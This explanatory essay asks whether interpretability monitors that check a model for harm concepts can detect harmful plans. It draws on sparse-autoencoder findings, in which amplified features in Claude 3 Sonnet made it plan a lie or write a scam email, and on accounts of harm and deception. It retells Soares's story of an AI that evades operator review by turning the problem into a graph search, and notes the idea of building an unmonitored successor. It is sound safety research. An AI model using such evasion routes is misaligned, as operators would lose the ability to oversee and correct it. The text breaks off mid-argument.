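# Can a dangerous AI plan be built from individually harmless steps of thought?

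## Features inside a neural network and the proposal to check them all

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks. Much of this work is motivated by safety, because a system that behaves well in tests may behave badly elsewhere, and its internal activity might reveal this before any damage occurs. One proposal is to catalogue every concept a model can represent, monitor which ones are active, and treat the absence of harmful ones as evidence that the model is not planning harm.

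Critics object that a plan's harm depends on its effects on the world. Synthesising a compound, writing a script and drafting a persuasive email are ordinary tasks, but some sequence of them could injure people even if no step includes a thought of injury. Defenders reply that a planner able to bring about an outcome must represent that outcome somewhere, so an inspector has something to find. Judging between these views requires knowing what a "concept" inside a network is and how one can be read.

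### Features as directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are called its activations. Just as a list of three numbers is a point in three-dimensional space, a list of several thousand is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions.

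A feature is a pattern in these activations, usually a direction in the space, that stands for something such as a topic, an object or a grammatical property. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear when each feature has its own direction. If several features are active at once, the activations are the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of that feature. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives approximately the list for "queen". The term "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily, and the paper offers three working definitions without committing firmly to any.

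Reading a feature takes only multiplication and addition. Suppose a layer has three numbers per token, and the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) stands for "this text is French". For a token with activations (2, 1, 3), the reading is 0×2 + 0.6×1 + 0.8×3 = 3. For a second token with activations (2, 4, −3), it is 0 + 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so that token shows no sign of French. A combination of the numbers, rather than any single one, represents "French".

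### Superposition

Each neuron is a single number in the list. Some neurons in image networks respond to more or less one thing, such as curves or dog snouts. Elhage and colleagues write that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Their explanation, called superposition, is that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to one another.

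They showed this in very small networks, each trained to compress a list of artificial features into a shorter list of numbers and then recover the original. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were active at once. When most features were zero most of the time, it stored more than two, with some interference between them. A purely linear network never did this. Storing the extra features depended on a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and so filters out some of the interference.

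Superposition can produce false readings. If five features have directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and only the first is active, with strength 1, then it reads 1, its two neighbours read about 0.31 each, and the remaining two read about −0.81. A network can discard those false readings by ignoring anything negative or small. But if the first and third features are both active with strength 1, each reads only 0.19, while the inactive second feature, which lies between them, reads 0.62. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at a time; otherwise, a reading can point to the wrong concept.

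Superposition is a serious obstacle to a complete inventory of features. Listing the neurons would otherwise list the features, but a network with superposition has more features than neurons, so someone has to find the features' directions first.

### Sparse autoencoders and probes

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes a list of activations *x* and tries to rebuild it from a large dictionary of directions *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, using only a few at a time:

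x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, *b* is a constant offset, and fᵢ(x) is the activity of feature *i*, which the autoencoder computes as a weighted sum of the activations followed by a ReLU. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ(x)·‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term penalises a poor copy. The right-hand term penalises activity in the dictionary, which pushes most features to zero on any given input, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. Afterwards, they (or, increasingly, other language models) look at the texts that activate each direction most strongly and try to label it. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) notes that some directions correspond to no interpretable feature.

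A linear probe starts from a concept the researcher has already chosen. The researcher collects examples with and without the concept and fits a direction that separates the two groups' activations. The simplest method is to subtract one group's average activations from the other's. Researchers have built probes for deception this way. A probe can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for, and it can also seem to find a feature that the layer doesn't contain. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes an image network with a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes, just before the layer that detects dog heads. A probe for dog heads on the earlier layer will still seem to find a dog head detector, because snouts, fur and eyes together predict a dog head.

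Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reported in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations the team had not expected. They did worse than probes and other simple methods when the team already knew which concept it was looking for. A proposal to catch dangers nobody has thought of therefore needs sparse autoencoders or something like them.

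### Enumerative safety

Enumerative safety is the proposal to list all of a model's features and conclude from the list that the model will not behave dangerously. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critical essay from 2023, credits the phrase to Nanda. The strategy is slightly older than the phrase. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* finds it in *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Interpretability Dreams*, both from Chris Olah's research group at the AI company Anthropic.

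In the 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues wanted confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, but saw no clear way to show it. A complete list of features would help because it would allow statements about all the basic units of the computation, including those behind dangers that nobody had foreseen. In a side note, they preferred the claim that features for deceptive behaviour take no part in certain circuits to the simpler claim that no such features exist. The simpler claim "isn't quite what we want", they wrote, because a model that represents the world has to represent bad behaviour too. A circuit is a group of features together with the connections through which they carry out a computation.

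Olah returned to enumerative safety eight months later and again presented it only as a hope. He wanted to support claims such as "a model will never lie", which have to hold in the worst case and in unfamiliar situations, whereas machine learning normally deals with averages. He suggested that a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over", but he called this vague and highly speculative and said the whole direction had a significant chance of failing.

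Applied to a running model, the hope rests on an inference:

1. The inspector knows every feature of the model and what each one stands for.
2. No harm concept is active, a harm concept being a feature that stands for harm or a kind of harm, such as deception, injury or sabotage.
3. Therefore no harmful plan is under way.

A harmful plan here means a sequence of actions that would cause harm if someone carried it out in the real world, whatever the planner has in mind. Neither Elhage and colleagues nor Olah put the inference in these words, and the 2022 paper's discussion of circuits is more careful. But any monitor that looks for harm concepts and reports no danger when it finds none relies on this inference.

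The conclusion does not follow without the further premise that every harmful plan involves an active harm concept at some point. The first premise also assumes that whatever the model represents is in some identifiable internal state that a list could include.

### What Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) provided the first large set of features on which the proposal could be tried. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, and built three dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

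They also found features for deception, power-seeking, secrecy, backdoors in computer code, scam emails and the development of biological weapons. One responded to treacherous turns, and another to biding one's time while hiding one's strength. These features influenced what the model did. When the researchers forced the secrecy feature to five times its normal maximum, the model used its scratchpad to plan a lie to the user. Forcing up the scam-email feature could make the model write a scam email that its safety training would normally make it refuse.

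This rules out the crude version of enumerative safety for any model of this kind, because the list of features includes deception. Templeton and colleagues thought this unsurprising, since models are trained on so many stories of betrayal, and warned readers against inferring much from it. They pointed out that knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying are different things.

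One of their examples supports the warning. They asked the model for instructions to make methamphetamine, then checked which feature contributed most to the word "cannot" in its reply. It was a general harm feature, one that responds to texts about drugs, violence and abuse. The feature was active because the model was refusing, so an alarm wired to it would have gone off at exactly the behaviour Anthropic wanted. Such false alarms make a monitor less useful, but they don't affect the key inference, which is that the model is safe when no harm concept is active.

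The first problem with the inference is its first premise. Templeton and colleagues believed they were far from finding all of the model's features, even in the one layer they studied, and thought it quite likely that they were short by orders of magnitude. Finding the rest with the same method would take more computing power than training the model took. Rare concepts require especially large dictionaries. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens, the dictionary needs on the order of a billion working features before one of them is likely to represent that concept alone. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never became active over a sample of ten million tokens.

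More computing power would solve some of this. It might not solve another problem, which the paper mentions only briefly. A model can refer to something without having a feature for it. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are together enough to pick out New York City. If a model can represent a harmful outcome in the same way, by combining features that are not harm concepts, even a perfect list of features might have no entry for that outcome.

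The most active features are not always the ones that matter. Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. Features for the Los Angeles Lakers and for California helped produce the answer (Sacramento), yet they ranked only 70th and 97th by activity. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the greatest effect on the answer. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it suggests that a monitor would have to check weakly active features as well as strongly active ones.

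### Where the ambition stands

Researchers now disagree about whether full understanding is a sensible goal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, described the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and a month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that an "MRI for AI" might be five to ten years away. Nanda argued in 2025 that no current method, internal or behavioural, offers a highly reliable safeguard against superintelligent systems. His reasons included superposition, the error built into the available tools, and the difficulty of proving that a model is not deceptive, since an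 inspector who finds no deception may have missed it. He still wanted interpretability as one imperfect defence among several. By December his team had turned from near-complete reverse engineering to problems on which it could measure progress, and its post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urged others to do the same. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replies that the older programme is still alive, and points to progress in finding circuits that are both simpler and more faithful to what the network does. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list complete mechanistic understanding as one of six current orientations in the field, but consider it unclear whether present methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

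Suppose the ambitious side succeeds, so that the list of features is complete, the labels are right, and an inspector can always see which features are active. Could a harmful plan still be under way in a model while every harm concept in it is inactive?

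## Harm, harmful outcomes and harmful aims told apart

The answer depends on what makes a plan harmful. In one example, a factory asks an AI to cut its cooling costs. The AI models the flow of a nearby river, reads the factory's water permit, and schedules pumps so that river water replaces expensive electric chillers. The water evaporates in the cooling towers instead of returning to the river, and the wells of a village downstream run dry.

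The same AI might fit a model, read a document or draw up a timetable in any other job, but the villagers are still without water. The harm, under the most widely held philosophical definition, is what happened to the villagers and does not include the planning.

### Harm as a comparison

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if she would have been better off without it. In *Harm* (2015), the philosopher Nathan Hanna defines an event as harmful overall for a person if she is better off in the closest possible world, meaning the one most like ours, where it doesn't occur. This definition compares how well off a person is in two situations and doesn't mention anyone's thoughts. Hanna agrees with the philosopher Ben Bradley that a boulder that lands on someone harms her just as much whether it fell by itself or somebody pushed it. The pusher's intentions affect only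 how much blame he deserves.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. For outcomes that one can list, the harm done by an action is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that might have happened instead. (The paper has an integral, which also covers outcomes on a continuous scale.) In the river example, the terms are as follows:

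- *a* is the action taken, running the pumps, and *ā* is the default action to compare it with, such as keeping the chillers.
- *x* is the context, which the action can't change, such as the summer's rainfall.
- *y* is the actual outcome: the wells are dry.
- *U* measures how well off the affected people are.
- *P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y)* is the probability that the default action would have led to y*, given everything that in fact happened.
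- *max{0, …}* counts an alternative only if people would have been better off in it. Alternatives in which they would have been worse off count as zero and don't cancel any harm.

Suppose the village has 100 households, *U* is the number with water, and the pumps have left all of them dry. Suppose also that if the factory had kept its chillers, the wells would have held with probability 0.9 in a summer with this rainfall, and would have failed anyway with probability 0.1. The harm is then 0.9 × (100 − 0) + 0.1 × 0 = 90 households. The probabilities have to come from a causal model, since nobody can observe the same summer both with and without the pumps.

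Counting good and bad outcomes isn't enough to measure harm, as a medical example shows. A disease kills half of those who go untreated. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. A second drug cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive. But half of the patients killed by the second drug would have recovered without treatment, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first drug's is zero. The second drug's larger expected benefit (0.4 against 0.3) offsets this harm, so the survival rates are equal.

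An agent can do harm in this sense without any interest in doing so. In the formula, *U* describes the preferences of the person affected, and Richens and colleagues point out that the agent "could be entirely unaware" of them. They also prove a stronger result about any agent whose objective scores only actions and their outcomes, without comparing them to what would have happened otherwise. For every such agent, some change in how its environment works would mean that its best-scoring action can be needlessly harmful, which is to say that another action would serve the person at least as well with less expected harm. This holds even if the agent is retrained after the change, and even if its objective is the person's own welfare. The proof assumes that the person cares about outcomes and not only about which action the agent takes. If the theorem is a guide to real systems, an agent needs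 to do more modelling to avoid harm reliably than to cause it.

### Baselines and pre-emption

The formula requires a default action, and Richens and colleagues leave the choice to whoever is asking. If a patient dies untreated, a passing bystander who did nothing caused no harm, because doing nothing is the default for a bystander. A doctor who did nothing did cause harm if guidelines required treatment. The AI's pumping schedule harms the village compared with the chillers, but it might not compared with an older schedule that drew even more water. People who choose different defaults can therefore disagree about whether a plan is harmful even when they agree on every fact about it.

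Pre-emption causes more trouble for the counterfactual account. In one of Bradley's cases, Batman dies of a heart attack moments before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so on this account the heart attack didn't harm him, which Bradley finds hard to believe. Likewise, if a bottling plant upstream had been about to take the same river water, the villagers would have lost it anyway, and the AI would have left them no worse off.

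Hanna accepts that the heart attack wasn't harmful overall, provided that it hurt no more than the cannonball would have. He adds that it was harmful *pro tanto*, or as far as it went, because it belongs to a group of events that together deprived Batman of his future. Richens and colleagues separate total harm from direct harm. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them, the total harm to Bob is zero. To find the direct harm, they keep fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing and ask what would have happened if Alice had stolen nothing either. Bob would have kept his clubs, so Alice's theft harmed him directly.

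Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start instead from a formal theory of causation. Under their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for her than some default level of welfare. Their example is a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a camp. It can't tell whether the camp belongs to refugees or to rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. It considers only the refugees' welfare, bombs the camp, and kills the refugees it was meant to protect. They would have died anyway, but Beckers and colleagues hold that the drone harmed them. Richens and colleagues object that this definition is too broad. They imagine an officer who doesn't swim out to save a drowning soldier. An enemy sniper shoots the soldier, and a different sniper would have shot him if the officer had tried to save him. Under the definition, the officer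 is a cause of harm, although he could not have saved the soldier.

Some of these repairs take the agent's reasons into account. Hanna discusses a violent man who chokes a philosopher but would have dismembered him if he hadn't taken anger-management classes. To avoid concluding that the choking was a benefit, Hanna compares it with a world in which the man doesn't try to hurt the philosopher at all, and he uses the man's intentions to decide which acts belong together. Richens and colleagues consider someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. They measure total harm because the shot was meant to prevent the torture. In both cases the intention helps select the comparison, but neither account makes intention a condition for harm in general, so an earthquake can harm people on both.

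The concept of harm is still disputed. Bradley called it a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with less problematic ones. According to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh argues that in most ordinary cases it is neither true nor false that the victim would otherwise have been better off. These are serious problems for a general theory of harm, but the river example hardly depends on one. Nobody else is waiting to take the water, the factory could have kept using its chillers, and the villagers are clearly worse off than they would have been if it had.

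### Four things that can come apart

Someone who calls a plan harmful may have any of four things in mind:

1. The plan causes harm.
2. The planner represents the harmful outcome, which means that some internal activity stands for that outcome and influences which action the planner chooses.
3. The planner represents the outcome *as* harmful.
4. The planner aims at the outcome, which means that it chooses the plan for the sake of that outcome.

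Three variants of the river example show how these differ. In all three, the pumps run and the village loses its water, and only what is inside the AI varies.

| Variant | Plan causes harm | Planner represents the outcome | Represents it as harmful | Aims at it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the village is absent from the AI's model | yes | no | no | no |
| B: the well level is there only as a number | yes | yes | no | no |
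| C: the AI knows that people will go without water | yes | yes | yes | no |

In variant A, the flow model ends at the factory's own stretch of river. The AI stays below the permit's maximum volume. No active feature in the AI represents the village, its wells or their failure, so an inspector with a perfect list of those features would find no sign of the harm.

In variant B, the permit also imposes a charge whenever the water at a monitoring point, W7, falls below three metres. The AI predicts the level at W7 under each possible schedule, weighs the charge against the savings on electricity, and picks a schedule that takes the level to zero. W7 is the village well, but nothing in the AI connects the number with drinking water. The AI represents the outcome and acts on it under a neutral description that doesn't mark it as harmful. A low level counts against a schedule only as an expense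 to the factory, like the electricity bill.

In variant C, the AI has read a letter from the village council. It predicts that 100 households will have no water and classifies this as a serious harm, but goes ahead because its task gives the harm no weight. A monitor for harm concepts could detect this reasoning. The AI foresees the drought as a side effect but does not aim to cause it. People have long disputed how much foreseeing a harm differs morally from intending it.

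*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) gives a test for aims, taken from earlier work on intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to choose a different plan were that outcome guaranteed to happen anyway. If the wells were certain to fail whatever the AI did, the AI in variant C would still run the pumps, because it would still want the savings. An AI that pumped in order to drive the villagers off their land could leave the pumps off, because the purpose of its plan is to make the wells run dry.

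The four don't form a sequence in which each requires the ones before it. An AI whose score rises as the water level at W7 falls aims at an empty well without representing the emptiness as harmful. An AI that sets out to ruin the village but has a faulty pump aims at harm without causing any.

### The same computation in an empty valley

Suppose the factory is instead beside an identical river in a valley where nobody lives. The flow data, the permit and the electricity prices are the same, and W7 is a gauge in ground that nobody uses. In variants A and B, the AI receives the same inputs, so it has identical activations and produces the same pumping schedule. When the factory was beside the village, that schedule harmed 90 households, but here it harms nobody because nobody's welfare depends on the water.

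No method that reads only the activations can tell these two runs apart, however good its list of features. An inspector would also need to know what lies downstream. But if Variant C were moved to the empty valley, an AI with the same activations would falsely believe that 100 households were about to lose their water, so a monitor would raise the alarm over a plan that hurts nobody.

The two valleys are an extreme case because the AI must receive exactly the same information in both. An AI with maps, census data and the council's letters would receive different inputs beside the village, and its activations would probably differ too. Activity inside a model doesn't determine whether its plan is harmful, but a well-informed planner's activations may still contain some information about the people its plan affects.

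### Deception with and without an aim

Deception is one of the things safety researchers most want to detect, and definitions differ on whether it requires an aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) separates the question of what deception is from whether it is wrong, and only the first question matters here.

Sahbane and colleagues draw on that entry to define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one doesn't hold oneself. They use a formal version from Ward and others' *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023). A signaller deceives a target about a claim if the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the claim, and the signaller doesn't believe it.

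They illustrate it with a small war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the army knows which. It can defend or retreat. An opponent sees the army's choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the army is weak. The army gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, plus 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. In equilibrium, the army always defends, and the opponent attacks only if the army retreats. A weak army therefore scores 2 by defending, whereas if it honestly retreated it would be attacked and score 1.

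To test for intention, suppose the opponent was certain not to attack. The weak army would then retreat and score 3, so it defends in order to prevent an attack. The opponent acts as if the army were strong and would have attacked had it known the truth, so it has a false belief under the definition. The weak army doesn't believe that it is strong, so all the conditions for deception hold.

This definition requires an intention, but it is entirely about behaviour, because belief and intention both depend on how the agent would act if circumstances were different. It doesn't require any internal state that represents deceiving, so an agent could count as an intentional deceiver even if an inspector found no feature for deception in it. The paper's deception detector is also behavioural. It checks the conditions against the players' policies in every possible setting of the game, which is practical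 only because the game is tiny.

Functional definitions of deception don't require intention. The loosest would count any output that misleads a person. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, use a stricter definition, under which a signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief at odds with the signaller's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and thereby gives the signaller an actual or potential benefit. To exclude errors, such as invented citations that happen to please a user, they look for signals that recur in similar situations, become more likely the more they benefit the signaller, and demonstrably change what the receiver does. This definition still refers to the signaller's belief, so it isn't purely about effects on the receiver.

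The same behaviour can count as harmful under one definition and not under another. Suppose the AI in variant B truthfully notifies the village council every month, as the permit requires, that the factory's water use is within the legal limit. The council concludes that the wells are safe and does not object, so the pumps keep running.

The notice counts as deception under the loosest functional definition because it misled the council. It plausibly meets Chen and colleagues' conditions too, if the AI's prediction for W7 counts as a belief and the notices keep having this effect. It is not deception under the intentional definition, because the permit requires the notice and the AI would have sent the same one even if the council had been certain not to object. In variant A, the council is just as wrong, but the AI has no belief about the wells that could conflict with the council's, so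 the notice is hard to count as deceptive even under Chen and colleagues' definition.

Such choices of definition can decide an argument before anyone examines a network. For example, someone might claim that a model can deceive people while no feature for deception is active in it. This is easily true if deception means misleading someone. But if it means acting on an internally represented aim to mislead, then a deceptive model must contain a representation of that aim, and half the case for monitoring is true by definition. Under either definition, an inspector would find the same thing in the AI that wrote the notices.

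The same goes for "harmful plan". If a plan is harmful because of its consequences, variant A is a harmful plan with no active harm concept, and the critics of enumerative safety need no further argument for that result. If only plans that aim at harm counted, none of variants A, B and C would qualify, and the defenders' position would look far stronger than the villagers' situation warrants. But the AI in variant A dried up the wells by accident, and might have left them full if the river had been different or the permit stricter. No definition settles whether a planner could reliably cause such harm, adjusting its steps whenever something got in the way, with no harm concept active at any point.

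## The argument that harmless steps can form a harmful plan

In March 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023) that an AI could get around obstacles to a deceptive plan without thinking any recognisably deceptive thought. The essay came out of conversations with researchers at large AI companies who thought that simply training an AI not to be deceptive had a decent chance of working. Soares treats deception mainly as an example of a broader difficulty, and his argument also applies to other kinds of harm.

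Soares starts with two ways anti-deception training is already known to fail. Interpretability tools might miss the early stages of a deceptive thought, so that developers can penalise only deceptive outputs. Or, if developers train against the thoughts their tools detect, the AI might learn to think in ways the tools can't read. Soares accepts that both problems are real but thinks there is a deeper one, which he illustrates with an AI whose anti-deception training seems to have worked.

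### A story about a laboratory

The AI designs experiments for a biology laboratory that people operate. Training has given it an internal mechanism that detects deceptive thoughts as they begin and stops them. Some of the AI's lines of thought just stop, and it isn't aware of the mechanism that stops them.

The AI has gathered a large number of experiments into one very long message. Before sending it, the AI checks for problems and notices that longer messages have led to longer delays before the laboratory starts work, and that the delays grow faster than the messages do. Extrapolating, it estimates a chance of more than 1% that this message will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

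In fact, the delays occur because operators read long messages and decide whether to discard them. Two safety measures keep the AI from finding this out. Its developers followed older research on how to interrupt an AI safely and left it with no memory of discarded messages. Its anti-deception mechanism also deletes any thought about operator review, because such thoughts are a first step towards evading that review. As a third safety measure, the AI has learned to be very careful about accidents that tie up a lot of resources, so the problem seems urgent to it.

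A cognitive step is one piece of a model's processing that contributes to a plan, such as recalling a fact or ordering tasks. An innocuous step is a cognitive step that also serves harmless tasks and involves no active harm concept. The AI in the story takes roughly these steps:

| Step | Where else it is useful | What it does here |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce a plan to its outline and look for flaws | Noticing that a battle plan sends one soldier against a battalion | Reveals the delays |
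| Start work on any new obstacle | Almost every task | Makes shorter delays a goal |
| Search past records for a pattern | Finding the cause of any fault | Links delays to long messages, unfamiliar content and the style of the operators' questions that day |
| Investigate a line of thought that has stalled | Recovering from errors | Shows that work on the delays keeps stopping |
| Translate a problem into an abstract form | Using long division to share out apples | Turns the laboratory and its operators into a graph |
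| Search the graph for a route to a goal | Strategy games and network routing | Finds the plan |

The work stalls after the search through past records, when the AI is about to think about why the operators matter, and stalls again when the AI retries. The AI then translates the problem into a graph, a set of points joined by lines, with a number on each line and one point marked as the goal. A search of the graph finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send the long message only after a dozen or so much smaller ones. The anti-deception mechanism doesn't respond because it has never operated on graphs.

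A small version of this search, with invented numbers, shows why it might not. Suppose that sending the long message immediately means a delay of 40 days. Sending the small messages first takes 2 days and cuts the delay to 15. Waiting until Thursday as well takes another 3 days and cuts the delay to 1. The totals are 40 days, 17 days (2 + 15) and 6 days (2 + 3 + 1), so the AI sends the small messages and waits for Thursday. A haulage company could do the same sums, in hours of driving, to compare three roads. A detector that uses only the graph can't flag the AI's laboratory plan without also flagging the company's route planning. Soares adds that making the mechanism respond to graphs might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

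Soares describes some of the numbers in the graph as the operators' tendency to check the AI's outputs carefully. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the story, in which the AI can't think about operator review. The story makes sense if the AI has only numbers that predict delays, and "tendency to check" is an outsider's description of them. The AI would then represent the operators' scrutiny under a neutral description, as the AI in the river example represented a village well as a number. One commenter, who had earlier published a list of ways to defeat interpretability tools, similarly read the delay as a stand-in for the forbidden observation that the monitors found something suspicious.

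The story also doesn't show whether anyone is harmed. The long message may contain only useful experiments. The plan makes the operators less likely to stop something they would have wanted to stop, but it is harmful only if stopping that thing would have prevented harm. The stricter definitions of deception also require that the operators end up with a false belief, and it isn't clear what that belief would be.

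### The argument in four premises

Without the laboratory, and with harm in place of deception, the argument is roughly this:

1. Whether a plan is harmful depends on facts about the world.
2. The steps that make a planner competent are general, and each is harmless by itself.
3. A competent planner recombines these steps in new ways that serve its goal.
4. A check for harm concepts reads the steps and not what they add up to.
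5. Therefore a harmful plan can pass the check.

The example of the two valleys supports premise 1, because the same pumping schedule hurt people in only one of them. Soares goes further, arguing that it is a fact about the world that deceiving the operators would advance the AI's objectives, and that a general problem-solver is good at exploiting such facts. Deception would advance many objectives, but not all. If the AI wanted above all to keep its operators well informed, evading their review would not help it. Soares's claim is therefore partly about the AI, which matters for the remedies.

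Premise 2 is plausible for methods. Looking for patterns, simplifying and changing one's point of view are useful almost everywhere. Soares argues that developers can't remove them without severely weakening the AI, whereas an aversion to openly deceptive thoughts does little harm to its performance on training tasks. But a step also includes what the method is applied to. Searching records for a pattern is innocuous, but searching them for the days when the operators are least careful is much less so, and might alarm an inspector who could read the content of that step. In the story, the translation into a graph removes the revealing content. Premise 2 is therefore much easier to defend for a planner that habitually works in abstract formats than for one that reasons about people as people.

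Premise 3 comes close to a definition of competence. The new combination doesn't need any precedent in training. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network through many small adjustments, can build up the habit of translating problems over thousands of tasks that have nothing to do with deception. The first deceptive use of that habit can then appear all at once, with no weaker version for developers to catch earlier. (What steers the AI towards the useful combinations is a separate question, and it is where the defenders of monitoring begin.)

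Soares doesn't say how often a new combination would be deceptive, and the risk depends heavily on that rate. If one in a thousand were deceptive, and each combination were independent of the others, the chance of at least one deceptive plan among a thousand combinations would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. At one in a million, it would be about 0.1%. Real combinations wouldn't be independent, because an AI that has found one workaround can use it again.

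Premise 4 is the easiest to doubt. It is true of the anti-deception mechanism in the story, a filter trained to catch familiar kinds of deceptive thought. A complete list of features, which is the goal of enumerative safety, would be a much better tool. It would include whatever stands for the operators in the graph, although someone would still have to work out that a certain number measured the operators' scrutiny. The story is therefore a stronger objection to filters that learn from examples than to a complete list. Premise 4 also doesn't apply to someone who examines the finished plan as well as the steps.

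Soares gives an extreme case in which even a good check on the AI's thoughts might not be enough. An AI might conclude that it isn't clever enough for a task and write another AI to do it. If it doesn't copy its anti-deception mechanism into the new system, the new system may deceive people. Leaving out the mechanism is not itself deceptive, and the AI can do it without thinking about what any particular person believes.

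### Possible, likely, and likely after training

People who accept the argument could draw any of three conclusions from it.

The weakest conclusion is that a harmful plan can form without an active harm concept. This needs premises 1 and 4, and just one case in which innocuous steps are enough to produce harm, such as the AI whose river model ended at the factory's boundary. It doesn't need premise 3, because the planner may cause the harm by accident. The conclusion is enough to refute the claim that a plan must be harmless if a monitor flags nothing, but it leaves open whether monitors would miss one harmful plan in ten or one in a billion.

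The stronger conclusion that such plans are likely requires all four premises, including the stronger version of premise 1, that harm is often useful to the planner. *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* supports that version by arguing that there are straightforward reasons to expect powerful AIs to deceive people at least sometimes, unless developers do something specific to prevent it. The paper distinguishes this claim from the more disputed prediction of deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training to protect goals that its developers would want to change.

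But an AI that often deceives people may also often think about deceiving them. If nothing discourages such thoughts, the obvious way to mislead an operator is to consider what the operator believes and how to change it. A monitor for deception could catch that reasoning. The four premises don't explain why planners would avoid harm concepts while planning harm, so they don't show that harmful plans will usually escape the monitor.

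In Soares's story, developers train a model against harmful thoughts. He mainly argues that this training makes plans without active concepts of harm likely. It blocks the direct route to a deceptive plan, but deception would still help. One commenter compared this to an obstacle on a straight path. The shortest route now runs close around the obstacle, and nobody needs bad intentions to take it.

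Whether the training makes matters worse depends on what the AI does when its first plan fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained AI would form 100 deceptive plans in 1,000 tasks, and that a monitor would catch 95 of them. Developers then train the AI until the monitor never goes off. If the AI gives up on those 95 plans, 5 deceptive plans remain, and the training has worked well. If it finds another route for 40 of them, 45 remain. That is fewer than half of the original 100, but the monitor misses all 45, compared with 5 before the training.

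Soares expects a larger share of plans to take another route as AIs become more capable. A less capable AI may have only direct ways to deceive, and training can teach it to avoid them. A more capable one has more abstract ways to get the same benefits. Good results with today's systems would therefore be weak evidence about later ones. He compares this to a person who would refuse to stab a hundred civilians but might still drop a bomb that kills tens of thousands. Something similar can happen without any thinking, as when the computer scientist Charles Ofria's simulated organisms evolved to evade a test he had designed to limit their replication.

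This conclusion depends on premise 4 holding even for the best detector developers can build, and some researchers hope it won't. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that methods using a model's internal representations are more promising than those based only on its behaviour. If such detectors kept working under adversarial pressure, developers could use them to produce alignment as well as to measure it. In the example with invented numbers, a detector would pass this test if it still flagged most of the 40 rerouted plans.

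### Could the AI want to be honest?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the discussion of *Deep Deceptiveness* that the AI in the story was bound to find a way round its restrictions, because it used all its intelligence to make progress in the laboratory and none to be honest. Its aversion to deception was only a reflex. Byrnes argued that if the AI also had an equally strong, explicit desire to be honest and helpful, and endorsed that desire on reflection, it would look for subtle ways its plans might mislead the operators and be pleased to find and remove them.

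Another commenter doubted that the two desires could coexist for long. Wouldn't the AI come to see honesty as an obstacle to its laboratory work and get rid of it? Byrnes answered with a simple formula. Let *A* be the AI's success in the laboratory and *B* its success at being honest, and suppose that it tries to maximise

log(A) + log(B)

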